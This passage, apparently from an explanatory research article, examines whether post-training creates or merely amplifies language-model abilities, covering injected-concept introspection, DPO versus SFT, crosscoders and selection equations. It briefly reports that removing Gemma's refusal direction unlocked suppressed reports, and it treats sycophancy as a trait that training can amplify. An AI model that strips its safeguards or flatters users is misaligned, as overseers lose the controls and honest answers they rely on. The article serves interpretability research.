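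where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model at the start, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. SFT only raises the probability of the answers it shows.

To test whether this contrast was responsible, the researchers trained small adapters in several ways, mostly on 5,000 preference pairs and starting from the SFT version. The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points.

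| Training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Official SFT version | −11.5 |
| More SFT, on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 |

The ability depended on the contrast between good and bad answers, since SFT on the same preferred answers alone didn't help. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Training on any single subject produced at least some of the ability, and leaving out any one subject didn't remove it.

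The gains are modest. Even with an advantage of 14 points, most injections go undetected, and the adapter trained with ordinary DPO detected and correctly named the concept in only 7% of injection trials. But the difference from SFT is far larger than the margins of error, and it held when the researchers dropped the reference model or used a different contrastive loss.

### Did post-training create it?

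Judged only by what models do when prompted, the aligned models do produce something these base models cannot. Drawing more samples wouldn't help settle the question, since a model that says "yes" 40% of the time will soon produce a correct report by luck. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes the parts of Gemma's network responsible for these reports. By default, one set of features pushes the model towards answering "No". Another set responds to injected vectors and suppresses the first, which lets the model answer "Yes". The paper reports that this circuit is absent from the base model.

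However, the base model gained some of the ability from a single pass through 5,000 preference pairs on ordinary subjects, none of which were about detecting injected vectors. It is hard to see how these pairs could have taught the whole skill from nothing. More probably, the base network already reacted to unusual internal states, and DPO connected that reaction to the model's answers. If a model's abilities include what it can do after a small adaptation, the base model comes close to having this one.

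A model can also react to an injection internally while its answers deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, its answers almost always denied that anything had happened. When the researchers applied the output layer directly to the network's intermediate states, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

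The same might be true of a base model, so one plain transcript isn't enough to rule the ability out. Probing the base model's internal states for injections wouldn't settle the matter either, because a probe could find a large added vector in almost any network, even one that made no use of it. A better test would be to put several solved trials in the base model's prompt, with real injections at the right places, and see whether its next answer depended on its own state.

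Post-training also hides part of the ability. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% (see the first table) and the share of injections it both detected and named from 4.6% to 24.1%. The researchers suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts the same way they learn to refuse requests. If so, one part of post-training makes the reports accurate and another discourages the model from giving them.

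Whether to call any of this introspection is a separate dispute. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether a model that detects injections represents its own state as such, or only reacts to an irregularity and then reports it. It also discusses Lederman and Mahowald's argument that models notice that something is wrong but often guess what it is, choosing common concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest that the answers are partly informative. With nine possible concepts, a perfect answer would carry about 3.2 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, and the Qwen model's answers carried 1.05 bits with the extra document. Even if the models only react to irregularities, the post-trained models could tell some injections from trials without one, and the base models couldn't.

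### Comparing the networks directly

Post-training doesn't seem to change where a model stores facts, according to the comparisons that also examined the refusal and truthfulness directions. It somewhat changes how the model represents those facts, mostly by adapting the base model's representations, though some appear to be new. A new representation could still encode a fact the base model already stored, such as a date, in a form that later layers can use more easily.

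In the comparisons, "entropy neurons" also didn't account for the difference in confidence between aligned and base models. These neurons make all of a model's predictions more or less certain without much changing their order.

Researchers can also compare two models feature by feature. A feature is a pattern in the internal state that tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or a request for advice. One method, the crosscoder, learns a single list of features for both models and represents each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Each feature has two vectors, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If a feature's base-model vector has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

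The mathematics of the method can make an old feature look new. To keep the descriptions short, the usual training adds a cost for every feature in use, in proportion to its size. Suppose a concept contributes an amount a to the base model's state and the crosscoder reproduces an amount c of it. The crosscoder then minimises

(a − c)² + λc

where λ sets the cost. The best choice is c = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 1, a concept that contributes 0.4 in the base model and 3 in the chat model comes out as 0 and 2.5. It looks like a product of alignment, although the base model had a weak version of it all along.

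The same penalty can also make one feature look like two. It is as large for one shared feature as for two separate ones, so the crosscoder may list a shared concept once as "base only" and again as "chat only". Penalising the number of active features instead of their size removes this problem, because a shared feature then counts once. Researchers can catch the first error by checking what the crosscoder failed to reproduce. In the example above, the missing 0.4 would appear in the base model whenever the supposedly new feature was active in the chat model.

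A feature that passes these checks shows only that two networks represent something differently. Changing the internal states also shows what the rest of the network can do with the change. If adding one fixed vector makes a base model reason like its trained version, most of the machinery for reasoning must already be in the base model. The same logic applies to introspection in a post-trained model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that training a single such vector raised detection by 75 points on concepts that weren't used to train it. The vector was the same for every concept, so it couldn't have contained their names.

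### Selecting behaviours or creating them

If post-training mostly changes how common existing behaviours are, it should be possible to describe it in the way biologists describe natural selection. Soubki and colleagues show that the same equation covers both. Give every answer a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average score is then

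ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω × Δs

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The first term, the covariance, is positive if answers with the trait gain probability. The second term measures changes in the score of the same answer, which can happen when s measures something inside the network. For a trait that depends only on the text, the second term is zero.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic and a training step multiplies the probability of each of them by 1.5. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2, or 0.1, so the share rises to 30%. The rise is the same whether the reward favoured sycophancy or something that happened to go with it. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that rises in the second way a hitchhiker. In their arithmetic experiment, the sum of the estimated covariances closely tracked the measured rise in sycophancy.

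The equation can't show whether training created a trait, because it assumes that every answer possible after a training step was already possible before it. In a simulation with a fixed list of 16 actions per prompt, a trait that none of the actions had could never appear. But a language model gives almost every text some probability, so nearly any change counts as selection. A behaviour that goes from one answer in a billion to one in two fits the equation, though most people would still call it new.

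The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to predict what reinforcement learning will do to a model that has finished SFT. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts, and those attempts score Ā above average, then each batch of training raises the behaviour's log-weight (the logarithm of its relative frequency) by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Across 318 training runs, predictions based on this formula had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains that followed, better than predictions from pass@k alone. The report found that the SFT version gives a good indication of which alignment-related behaviours the final model will have, but that reinforcement learning can change their frequency dramatically.

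According to the formula, a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts initially grows 500 times as fast as an equally rewarded one that appears in one attempt in 1,000. A behaviour that never appears doesn't grow at all. The formula therefore models amplification well, but it leaves out how practice on one problem can improve answers to others.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a framework with related aims called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo's researchers and their co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, especially a misaligned one, so that developers can address the cause. They report testing it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework explains changes in how often a trait appears. Either selection or creation could produce such a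 change, because a trait absent from a sample may still have been present at a low rate.

Selection pressure alone may not predict which behaviours a model ends up with. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed an account that combines selection pressure with a prior, meaning how likely each pattern of thinking was before selection began. Under this account, one pattern can become much more common than another that earns the same reward. For a language model, much of the prior presumably comes from pretraining.

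Selection explains much of how alignment changes reasoning. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that during reinforcement learning, the success rate of each reasoning pattern stays fairly stable while the model changes how often it uses each one. This can raise accuracy substantially. Suppose a model has two methods, one that works 30% of the time and one that works 80% of the time. If it goes from using the better method in 20% of its attempts to 90%, its accuracy rises from 40% to 75%, even though it hasn't improved at either method.

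Introspection fits this account badly. Gemma's base model already wrote both "yes" and "no", and would have been right about 49% of the time if half the trials had injections. After post-training, the answers depended on whether there had been an injection, which was not true of the base model's answers, however often it gave each one.
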